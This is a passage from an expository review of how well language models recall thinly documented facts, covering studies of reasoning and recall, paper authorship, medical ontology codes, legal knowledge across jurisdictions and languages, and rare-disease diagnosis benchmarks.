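Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with such simple questions. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated until the filler was as long as the original. On 1,000 difficult factual questions, the model's accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with the filler. Even meaningless text gives a model more computation before it answers. Beyond about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more filler made the results worse.

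The content of the reasoning helps too. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts like these from the model's reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. Most of the improvement remained.

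These related facts come from the model's memory, so they can be wrong. On the same 1,000 questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared repeated answers to the same question.

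This is a particular concern for thinly documented subjects, where related facts are often rare too. A model reasoning about a Jersey deposit might list several facts about the English schemes, which could make it more likely to answer with the English penalty. Gekhman and colleagues did not test for this kind of confusion.

Training can also improve recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models trained to reason do not by default use their best reasoning when recalling facts, but can learn to reason better for this task. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes training that rewards a model's occasional correct answers until it gives them reliably. This training adds no new knowledge and works only if the model already gives the right answer sometimes.

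### Text outside Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply beyond Wikipedia. Even the least-read Wikipedia page is better documented than a municipal by-law. Developers are likely to prioritize Wikipedia when they choose training text, and many other websites copy it. A by-law may exist only as a PDF on a council's website, which the developer's software may have missed or filtered out. If the model never encoded the by-law, reasoning can produce only an inference or a guess, so failure to encode facts may still be the main problem on thinly documented subjects.

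The same method could test this directly. A researcher could give a model the text of a by-law up to the amount of a fine and ask it to continue. Some correct answers would be guesses, since fines tend to be round numbers, but the researcher could estimate how many by running the same test on an invented by-law.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, went beyond Wikipedia. They started from web pages that a common quality filter would remove from training data, and looked for facts on which two pages disagreed. For example, some websites give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The researchers asked 32 models, without access to search, 1,094 questions about such facts.

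The strongest models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed on only 2–3% of questions by giving a wrong answer or neither of the two accounts, compared with 42–81% for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This suggests that large models have learned a good deal from obscure pages, but the test didn't cover facts as thinly documented as by-laws. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if independent authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both answers, which excluded facts that appeared only on the obscure pages. A model could also avoid failure by giving either answer.

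Giving both answers was much harder. Kimi K3 did best, at 52.4%, and models tended to omit the answer that fewer documents supported. Similarly, if a law has changed but most web pages still describe the old rule, a model could easily leave out the current rule.

### Paper authors and medical codes

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether frequency matters. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked for the authors. They used each paper's citation count as a proxy for its rarity. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of all names, from the model's list and the true list combined, that appeared on only one of the lists, so it includes missing authors as well as invented ones.

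For papers with no more than two citations, the error rate was above 98% for every model. For the most-cited papers, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and to 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After controlling for field, year, title length and number of authors, Zhong and colleagues found that each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third. The prompt did not let the models decline to answer, so a user would probably see fewer invented names than these rates imply. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a smaller study of 100 references, found that citation count explained 56% of the variation in how accurately a model reproduced them.

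Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o one correct and three incorrect author lists for each paper and had it choose between them. Even for papers with no more than two citations, its accuracy was 79% after correcting for chance. The researchers conclude that the model mostly fails to retrieve authors rather than lacking the knowledge. This may overstate what it learned about each paper, since it could also have learned from other papers who works on a subject. When the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, accuracy fell but stayed far above chance.

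In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found that a concept's frequency had almost no effect on hallucination. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to match phrases from hospital discharge summaries to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts, and counted a code as hallucinated if it did not exist in the current American edition. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of hallucinated codes was −0.04. Some of the worst results were for abbreviations such as MCV and MCH, which are routine blood measurements.

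The choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference, because both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had one of the steepest declines in errors on the authorship task, and it was one of the three models that produced the near-zero correlation on codes.

A better explanation is the proxy Born and colleagues used for frequency, which was how often each concept came up in 100,000 discharge summaries. Doctors often write "MCV" in these summaries but have little reason to write its SNOMED CT code next to it, and a model needs text that contains both to learn the code.

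In an earlier experiment, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024, *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*) asked GPT-4 for the codes of terms in three biomedical catalogues and counted how often each term and code appeared in a large database of medical papers. Accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the code appeared (0.31 to 0.33) than with how often the term did (0.03 to 0.14). In the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of symptoms and other abnormalities, the average term appeared about 22,000 times and the average code once. GPT-4 got 8% of those codes right.

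Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that when a question and its answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. A proxy for thin documentation therefore needs to measure how often the connection between question and answer appears. For the Jersey question, that would mean counting pages that link an unprotected deposit with the correct fine.

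Even exact counts from public training data can mislead if they count the wrong thing. *MemoReason* (2026) reports no clear relationship between how often the names in a document appeared in a model's training data and how much worse the model did when fictitious names replaced them. But the average count for the names doesn't measure how often the facts about them appeared. However, *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) found that a concept's general popularity, measured on the open web, did predict whether models got its catalogue code right.

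The two studies also measured error differently, which probably contributed. Zhong and colleagues counted every wrong or missing author, while Born and colleagues' correlation covered only codes that don't exist. Born and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that another 41–56% of the models' answers were real codes for the wrong concept. If rarity mainly leads models to give the wrong real code, the correlation would miss most of rarity's effect. Zhong and colleagues also deliberately included many highly cited papers, which makes a trend easier to detect.

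The type of fact also matters. Do and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the right symbol for 95% of human proteins, regardless of how often the symbol appeared. Symbols such as GFAP, for glial fibrillary acidic protein, are abbreviations that a model can partly derive from the protein's name, and even the rarest in the test appeared more than 100 times on average. A SNOMED CT code, by contrast, is a long number ending in a check digit, so one wrong digit usually makes it invalid.

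Born and colleagues did not repeat their analysis with counts of the codes themselves, so the proxy remains the most likely explanation but is unproven. Results for codes with no recorded use support this explanation. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on nearly 19,000 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology. About 40% of the terms had no recorded use in describing a disease, and for those terms the models gave the right code only 0.3% of the time.

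Anyone can download the codes from a public catalogue, but that was evidently not enough for the models to recall them. A by-law that a council has published but nobody has discussed is in a similar position. Models should do better on by-laws than on arbitrary numbers, but only where the by-laws resemble other councils' rules.

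## Tests of legal knowledge across jurisdictions and languages

Law is a good field for testing the effects of thin documentation because jurisdictions have different rules for the same problems, such as getting a rental deposit back. A lawyer can also usually check a model's answer against an official text.

Researchers have used two kinds of test. In a paired test, they ask a model the same questions about several places and compare the error rates. In a single-jurisdiction test, they write questions about one country's law and report the score. People in that country can use the score to judge roughly how accurate a model will be, but it can't show that the model does worse there than elsewhere. A score of 75% on Colombian law might mean that the training data included too little about Colombia, or just that the questions were hard.

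### Federal courts in the United States

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic comparison in *Large Legal Fictions*, using four models from 2023 that are now mainly of historical interest. They took 5,000 cases from each level of the American federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, where most cases start. They asked the models questions such as who wrote an opinion, or whether the court upheld the decision under appeal. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of all responses that were false, counting abstentions as not hallucinated.

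No database held the answers to the hardest questions, such as what a case had decided, so the researchers asked each one twice and counted a hallucination if the answers contradicted each other. This misses any error that a model repeats, so the overall hallucination rates are minimums. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a summary for lawyers, gives them as 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2.

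The models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about the district courts. The questions caused part of this difference. When the researchers asked which court had decided a case, the citation in the question revealed the level of the court, which left one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts.

Prominence also mattered within the Supreme Court. Three of the four models made far fewer errors on the tenth of its cases that are most central in the network of legal citations. Models did well on the courts of appeals that cover New York and California and poorly on those in the middle of the country. Prominence doesn't explain everything, though, because they did worst on the court for the District of Columbia, which many lawyers consider the most influential court of appeals.

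### The same problems in three cities

All those courts belong to one exceptionally well-documented legal system. Comparing countries is harder because their statutes don't match one to one. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts from a practical problem and compares how each legal system deals with it.

Researchers took 100 requests for help from a legal advice forum on Reddit and rewrote them to remove any sign of where the person lived. A quarter concerned housing, a quarter employment, a quarter family matters, and the rest crime or traffic. They gave each request to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which powered the leading chatbots of late 2024, three times, once each for Los Angeles, London and Sydney as the place where the problem arose. This gave them 900 answers to mark.

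Each answer was supposed to cite a specific provision and summarise it, unless no written law applied. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. They called an error minor if the summary was still right in most essential respects, and major otherwise.

| City | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | No law cited | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 | 45% |
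| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 | 55% |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 | 61% |

The hallucination rate is the share of all answers with a minor or major error. Excluding answers that cited no law, most of which came from Gemini, raises the rates to 50%, 61% and 68%. Major errors varied more than minor ones, and for each of the three models, the rate of major errors differed between cities by more than chance would easily explain.

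The lawyers marked references strictly. In one answer about Los Angeles, a model correctly wrote that a landlord must return a deposit within 21 days, but it cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). The lawyers recorded a minor error, though the mistake would have done the tenant little harm. In an answer about a defendant who flees before trial in Sydney, a model described a court's power to issue an arrest warrant, but it cited a section that lets offenders challenge the parole authority's decisions. The lawyers recorded that as a major error. The rates therefore measure how accurately models described the law they cited, which isn't quite the same as how often they would have misled someone.

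Sydney answers that cited the state's tenancy law contained errors more often than those that cited Australia's national employment law. Models cited the national law, the Fair Work Act, 33 times, and 39% of those answers contained an error. They cited the state law, the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, 32 times, and all of those answers contained an error.

Curran and colleagues suggest that models have read less about the state law. However, models made more errors on housing questions than on employment questions in every city, so the subject accounts for some of the gap. The difference was 12 percentage points in Los Angeles, 13 in London and 37 in Sydney. If 12 or 13 points is normal, about 25 points are specific to Sydney, but this estimate is rough because there were only 75 answers for each subject in each city. On employment, models did about as well for Sydney as for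 Los Angeles.

Most of the Los Angeles answers also relied on state law, so state law isn't always a problem. But California has 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, so there is probably much more text about California's rules. California also gathers its law into a few large codes. Models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London, and a model may find the right provision more easily when there are fewer laws to choose from. The number of laws can't be the whole explanation, because models did better on London's rules than on Sydney's even though London's were the most scattered. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they present the amount of text only as a plausible cause.

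### Repeated answers as a warning sign

Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times. The answers varied even though they had set the models to choose the most probable word at each step. For each question, they marked only the most common answer and recorded how many of the ten responses matched it word for word, from one (all different) to ten (all identical).

The hallucination rate fell as this count rose, with a rank correlation of −0.89 (−1 would mean that the rate fell with every rise in the count). The likely reason is that a model gives most of the probability to one answer when it has learned a provision well, whereas when it has learned the provision badly, it spreads the probability over several plausible section numbers and wordings, and tiny variations in the computation can change which one it gives.

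The correlation of −0.89 probably overstates how well the method judges a single answer. It appears to be calculated from ten averages, one for each possible count, and averages hide many exceptions. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was weaker, at −0.60. The method also can't detect an error when a model has learned the wrong rule thoroughly, since a model that strongly associates deposits with the English penalty could give it for Jersey ten times out of ten. Because Curran and colleagues required a word-for-word match, a model could also get a low count merely by phrasing a correct answer in several ways.

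### Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent test of one jurisdiction. In it, 15 models answered 1,042 questions in Spanish without access to search. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists in each area of law reviewed them. Colombia has more than 50 million people, so its law is not especially obscure, but researchers have tested models on it far less than on American law.

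On the 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, accuracy ranged from 0.577 for Command R to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the other 737 questions, which required a written answer, the best score was 0.451, for GPT-5.4. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 got 45% of them right. Two other models compared each answer with an expert's reference answer, using the formula

score = 0.75 × F1 + 0.25 × similarity

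Similarity measures how close the two texts are in meaning. F1 compares their individual claims:

F1 = m / (m + (e + o)/2)

where m is the number of claims in the answer that match the reference, e is the number of extra claims that the reference doesn't support, and o is the number of reference claims that the answer omits.

Suppose the reference makes four claims, and a model's answer includes three of them plus three true claims that aren't in the reference. The answer contains nothing false, but its F1 is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6, and with a similarity of 0.8, it scores 0.65. An answer with the same similarity but no matching claims would still score 0.2. An average of 0.451 could therefore reflect many incomplete or differently focused answers as well as wrong ones.

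A legal expert, with two students who checked the citations, marked 323 answers without knowing which model had written them. They considered 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer, whereas GPT-5.4, marking automatically from a detailed scheme, rated only 8.8% useful. The human and automatic marks still ranked the 15 models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.88. This kind of automatic marking can therefore help someone choose between models, but it is a poor guide to how good any of them is. The 41.8% covers all 15 models, including the weak ones, with about 21 answers from each, so it isn't the best model's score.

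### Citations and majority votes

The same judge examined 5,140 citations of numbered laws and rulings in the models' answers to 350 of the questions. It classed 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real laws or rulings that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent. Misused real citations were far more common than the invented kind that have embarrassed lawyers in court, and a reader who only checks that the law or ruling exists won't notice them. Curran and colleagues had found the same, with only 0.5% of answers citing a law that didn't exist.

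Citation accuracy ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 also judged the citations, including its own, which could have biased the results. When the legal team checked a sample of answers, they agreed with its judgments in 91% of cases. They confirmed every bad citation it had flagged but found others it had missed, so the true accuracy may be somewhat lower than these figures.

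The models did worst on exact details. Of the ten written questions with the lowest scores, four required an article number from a 2022 conciliation statute, and three required the name of the judge who wrote a particular ruling. In Kalai and Vempala's terms, these are arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from general legal principles. Some of the rulings were also too recent to be in the models' training data.

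A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3% on the multiple-choice questions, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own. The models averaged about 75%, so the majority would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

The vote failed because the models made the same mistakes. When several models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote doesn't show which model that is. The models may share errors because, as Kandpal and colleagues found, different text collections tend to contain little about the same facts.

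These results do not show that models know Colombian law less well than, say, Spanish law, because the researchers did not ask matching questions about Spain. Within Colombian law, average multiple-choice accuracy was about 0.80 for labour, tax and civil law and 0.71 for procedural and administrative law, but the questions may have differed in difficulty.

### Which country's rules a model assumes

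The questions in these tests specified the jurisdiction, which people often forget to do. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) studied how models answer when it is missing. They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Mandarin Chinese and under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers was based on.

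When told to give a single answer, models assumed American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. Without added instructions, they more often compared several countries or answered in general terms. Even so, the American models assumed American rules in 29% of their answers in English and Chinese rules in 43% of their answers in Chinese. The language of the prompt shifted the assumed country in the same direction in all seven models.

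Wang and Suresh didn't check whether the answers were right for the country the model assumed. Their prompts also had less detail than most real requests, which may mention a town, a currency or an official form, so the percentages may overstate how often a model picks the wrong country in ordinary use.

The problem of models assuming the wrong jurisdiction is worse for small places that share a language with a large one. A tenant in Jersey who writes in English without mentioning the island will probably get American or British rules, even from a model that has learned the Jersey ones. This would look to the tenant like ignorance of Jersey law, but it is much easier to fix. The user can name the place, or the model can ask for it, as Wang and Suresh recommend.

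### Separating language from law

If a model gives a bad answer to a question in Arabic about Saudi law, the cause may be poor Arabic or too little training text about the law. To separate these causes, a researcher needs to ask about a well-documented law and a thinly documented one, each in both Arabic and English. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) did this with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. She wrote 60 questions about each law and gave them to three freely available models in both languages.

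| Model | Correct GDPR article | Correct Saudi article | All questions in English | All questions in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 76% | 65% |

The two middle columns cover questions that asked which article deals with a given matter. The last two cover every type of question about both laws. The results varied enormously with the law but fairly little with the language, and GPT-OSS did better in Arabic, so a Saudi company would gain little by translating its question into English.

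The models were also worse at recognizing when the Saudi law had no relevant article. Some questions asked for an article that doesn't exist, and the prompt allowed the models to reply that there was none. They did so for 89% of such questions about the GDPR but only 50% of those about the Saudi law. They did especially badly on deadlines that are in the Saudi implementing regulations but not in the law itself. In six of nine responses, they wrongly cited an article of the law as the source of the deadline.

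Alrajeh also tested whether the models confused the Saudi law with the better-known GDPR. Some questions concerned rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law doesn't, such as the right to move one's data to another company. The models never gave the GDPR's article number for these. When they made up an answer, they attributed the European right to a numbered article of the Saudi law. A user would find that harder to spot than an obviously foreign citation.

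Because of free usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, including just 55 from Gemini. All three models were well behind the strongest available. The Saudi law is also recent, which may explain part of the gap between the laws. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to account for it.

A gap in scores between languages is harder to interpret when the questions also differ. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) found that models did better in English than in Hindi on questions from Indian professional exams, including legal ones. However, the benchmark had more than twice as many English questions as Hindi ones, so the two sets can't have been identical.

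*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports that models' answers were generally more stable in English but sometimes more accurate in other languages.

Arabic has plenty of text online, so Alrajeh's results may not extend to languages with very little. The best evidence on those languages comes from outside law. *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable events around the world, found that translating questions into the local language made little difference for most regions but sharply lowered accuracy in two very low-resource languages, even for large commercial models. Accuracy can also fall without a rise in false answers. Qwen2-72B did worse in languages other than English largely because it refused to answer more often.

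### Law in minority languages

Few researchers have tested what models know about law in a minority language. Most recent work covers related tasks, such as translating judgments. One example is Mizo, which has about 830,000 speakers in north-east India. The problem there differs from the one with the Saudi law, because the High Court responsible for the state of Mizoram issues its judgments only in English. The law may therefore be quite well documented while many of the people it affects cannot read it.

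Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, had professionals translate 13,168 sentences from Indian judgments. They trained a small translation model on most of these and tested it on 1,000 others. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 20.3 to 27.5. It scored lowest, 19.7, on sentences chosen for their legal terms.

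Deciding when to keep an English legal term is one difficulty in translating into Mizo. Human translators nearly always keep "court" in English but usually translate "accused". The trained model left legal terms in English in 21.7% of the cases where the human translator had used a Mizo word. Singh and colleagues also warn that near-synonyms can change the legal meaning, for example by turning an accused person into a convict. A model that has learned a legal rule correctly in English could therefore give a misleading answer to a user who asks about it in Mizo.

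Other projects supply the legal text to the model, so they don't measure what it has learned. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) tests a system that searches Nepali case law. *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026) has models classify Ukrainian court decisions and extract information from them.

High scores on such tasks can be misleading. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, gave models court decisions from five countries and asked them, for example, what type of court had issued each one. The documents often contained the answer. On one Dutch task, a simple keyword search with no language model got 96% right, while always choosing the most common answer would have got 50%. After Ovcharov masked the words that revealed the answer, one model's accuracy on that task fell from 100% to 52%. In the Lithuanian set, every decision originally included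 a website header that stated the type of case.

### Small states

Lithuania, with just under three million people, is the smallest country in any of these tests, and its tasks involved reading supplied decisions. There appear to be no published tests of what models know about the national law of Pacific island states, African countries or the English-speaking Caribbean, or about the law of small European jurisdictions such as Jersey.

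A few tests come close to measuring knowledge of the law in thinly documented jurisdictions. *Where Are We?* (2025) describes AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that includes international law in 15 African languages. A model could do well on it without knowing anything about land law in Ghana. For the Caribbean, Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier test with 458 questions in the style of bar exams from Puerto Rico, Bolivia and Colombia. The best of five models got 79.7% right across the three places combined.

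Curran and colleagues expect error rates to be higher in smaller jurisdictions than in Sydney. Their results suggest this too, but they cover only three large English-speaking cities, which is little evidence for predicting error rates in Tuvalu. Models might also do better than expected on a small state that has copied much of its law from a larger country.

The gap probably exists partly because marking takes so much work. The Colombian project needed five student workshops and three specialist evaluators, which would be hard to arrange in a country with a few dozen practising lawyers. Automatic marking would still require specialists to write the reference answers. The three-city design would be easier to extend. Its 100 problems contain no local details, so a researcher could reuse them for Jersey or Samoa, and one local lawyer could check each model's 100 answers.

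## Tests on rare diseases

It is easier to test models on rare diseases than on the law of very small states, for which few questions with answer keys exist. Hospitals and medical journals hold the records of thousands of patients with rare diseases who eventually got a diagnosis. Researchers can remove the diagnosis from a record, give a model the rest and check whether it names the right disease.

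Doctors usually call a disease rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. According to Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), more than 7,000 diseases meet this definition, and together they affect over 300 million people. Their paper, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled the results of 15 studies.

As progeria shows, a rare disease isn't always a thinly documented one. Progeria also has a distinctive appearance, so a model may well recognise it from a short description. Other diseases have few patients, few published descriptions and no distinctive signs. *RareBench* (2024), an early set of test cases, notes that the signs of rare diseases often overlap with each other and with those of common diseases. A model can therefore miss a diagnosis because its training data included too little about the disease or because the patient's symptoms would also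 fit dozens of others, and its overall score doesn't show which.

### Scoring a list of suggestions

When a case is unclear, doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the findings, with the most likely first. Most tests ask models for the same thing and measure

top-k accuracy = cases with the correct disease among the first k suggestions / all cases

where k is usually 1, 5 or 10. If a model ranks the right disease fourth, it fails at top-1 but succeeds at top-5 and top-10. A specialist who can order tests may find a list of ten useful, while a patient at home is more likely to fix on the first suggestion. These measures don't penalise wrong suggestions, so they reward guessing in the way that Kalai and colleagues describe.

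Deciding whether a suggested diagnosis is correct can also be difficult. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026), which compares the models with older diagnostic software, cites a study in which two people marking 80 published cases agreed on only 66% of the scores. Reese and colleagues instead used software that matched each suggestion to a catalogue of diseases. It accepted a slightly more general answer, such as "geleophysic dysplasia" for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia type 2, because doctors need a genetic test to tell the types apart. Other researchers set different limits on how general an answer can be, so small differences between studies mean little.

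### Hospital notes and published cases

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from ordinary hospital notes. More than half of the entries in Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases, have no direct equivalent in the hospital's billing codes, so the researchers used a language model to search the notes of 1,000 patients for rare diseases, check each mention and match it to Orphanet. This produced 223 candidates. Four medical students then judged whether each was a real rare disease in that patient, and the researchers kept those on which at least three students agreed. This left 192 diagnoses in 145 patients.

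The researchers gave five open models a list of each patient's symptoms and other findings and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. Llama 3.3 70B did best, ranking the right disease first for 20% of the diagnoses and in the top ten for 40%. The weakest model, Mixtral, had the right disease in its top ten for 23%. OpenBioLLM 70B, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, did so for 26%.

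The lists averaged 128 findings per patient. Discharge summaries cover everything that happened during a hospital stay, so many of the findings presumably had nothing to do with the rare disease. Models did better when more of the findings matched Orphanet's description of the disease. The test includes only diseases that a doctor had already recognised and written down, so it doesn't measure how well models do on patients whose disease everyone missed.

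Most other tests use published case reports, which are easier to obtain but may be in the models' training data. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the 15 studies into 19 combinations of system and test, with an average top-1 accuracy of 43%. They judged 18 of the 19 to be at high risk of data leakage (the models might have seen the answers in training).

Models don't consistently score higher on published cases, although leakage should make these easier. Reese and colleagues gave seven models 5,213 published cases, and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, listed the right disease first in 23.6% of them and in the top ten in 36.8%. These figures are close to Llama's on hospital notes, although the two tests cover different diseases. Reese and colleagues also reduced each case to a list of findings, which removed the original wording a model might have remembered.

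*Integrating Chain-of-Thought and Retrieval Augmented Generation Enhances Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) tested the same models on notes derived from published cases and on a set of real clinical notes called Arcus. Llama 3.3 70B's top-1 accuracy was about 20% on the published cases and 8% on the real notes, while a second model's fell from 20% to 11%. The real notes were messier, which probably explains part of the drop, but a score on published cases can still overstate how well a model will do in a hospital.

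### Specialist systems

Models with specialist training have scored much higher. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues describe RareSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter model they trained on about 149,000 medical texts, including 48,852 patient records. On 4,306 other records from the same hospitals, its top-ranked diagnosis was correct 68.4% of the time. It also did well on 283 records from other hospitals, scoring 71.9% compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.

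RareSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 19.2% when Yang and colleagues replaced the full records from the training hospitals with lists of findings that software had extracted. Full records contain information that such lists leave out, including scans, family history and responses to treatment. They can also contain genetic findings, which may almost reveal the diagnosis. A high score on full records therefore reflects both what a model knows about the disease and how well it uses the evidence that doctors have gathered.

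*RareLens* (2026), by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, combines the answers of several general models. The researchers found that the models often made different mistakes, and they trained another program to weigh the models' suggestions against each other. In a test on 8,567 cases, using only information from a first visit, the system's first suggestion was correct in 65.5% of cases, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5. With laboratory and imaging results, the figures rose to 88.4% and 81.0%. But most of the cases the researchers collected were published reports, and they removed cases without enough clinical detail, which are probably the hardest to diagnose.

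DeepRare is an agent system, in which a language model works through a case in several steps and consults outside sources. Nguyen and colleagues report that its top-1 accuracy averaged about 57% on seven public tests, against about 26% for the baseline model without these aids. DeepRare's accuracy ranged from 29% on a set of hospital cases covering 355 diseases to 73% on RAMEDIS, a collection covering 74 diseases with about eight patients for each.

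A later outside test of DeepRare gave lower figures. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, by a different group also listed as Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), compared DeepRare with the group's own 32-billion-parameter model, RaDaR, on records from three Chinese hospitals. RaDaR's top-5 accuracy was 67%, 73% and 84%, while DeepRare's was 32%, 37% and 63%. However, RaDaR had the full text, while DeepRare relies on lists of findings. Given only such lists, RaDaR scored 35%, 29% and 56%, no better overall than DeepRare. The researchers also had to run DeepRare without one of its usual search tools and with a smaller collection of similar cases.

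### Comparisons with Exomiser

Geneticists had software for this task before language models. Exomiser, one of the most widely used programs, compares a patient's findings with curated descriptions of diseases and ranks the genes that might be responsible. On Reese and colleagues' 5,213 cases, it ranked the right answer first in 35.5%, compared with 23.6% for o1-preview. But in Yang and colleagues' test on records from outside hospitals, Exomiser scored 4.6% and GPT-5 scored 57.8%.

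The main reason for this reversal is probably how each study prepared the findings. Experts had compiled the lists for Reese and colleagues' cases by hand, whereas Yang and colleagues used software to extract findings from messy notes. When Yang and colleagues gave Exomiser only the findings that matched the catalogue's description of the patient's disease, its top-5 accuracy rose from 13% to 43% among patients with more than four such findings. This can't be done for an undiagnosed patient, because choosing the findings requires knowing the diagnosis, but it shows how much irrelevant findings reduce Exomiser's accuracy.

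Both studies also used Exomiser without genetic data, although geneticists get better results when they include it. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 4,877 patients with a confirmed genetic diagnosis in which Exomiser used both genome data and symptoms, and ranked the correct gene first for 82.6% of them. A language model that reads only symptoms would have to be extremely accurate to compete with that. Its advantage is greater when a patient has not had a genetic test, or when no expert has time to turn the notes into a list of symptoms.

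### Accuracy as diseases become rarer

These overall scores don't show whether models do worse on the rarest diseases. *One Score, Two Decisions* divides results by prevalence, using a sample of 2,000 patients from published cases. Here "less rare" diseases affect at least 1 in 100,000 people, and "ultra-rare" diseases affect fewer. All the systems received the same findings, and the table gives their top-1 accuracy.

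| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, symptoms only | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Researchers' matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The small models did reasonably well on the less rare diseases and almost always failed on the ultra-rare ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from 2026, lost just over half of its accuracy. The two programs in the last rows compare a patient's findings with a database of disease descriptions, and their accuracy fell much less than that of the small models. The findings of patients with ultra-rare diseases therefore often still pointed to the right answer, but the language models failed to make the connection.

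The database and the test cases partly come from the same publications, which weakens this comparison. The 25.6% figure excludes findings supported only by the patient's own case report, but a stricter correction lowered it to 5.2%. Some diseases also have many patients in the sample. When the researchers weighted each disease equally, the small models' accuracy was two to six times lower on ultra-rare diseases, rather than roughly nine to 25 times lower.

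Scarce text may not fully explain the gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases. The gap hardly changed when the researchers compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, but they had too few matching pairs to rule out scarce text as the explanation.

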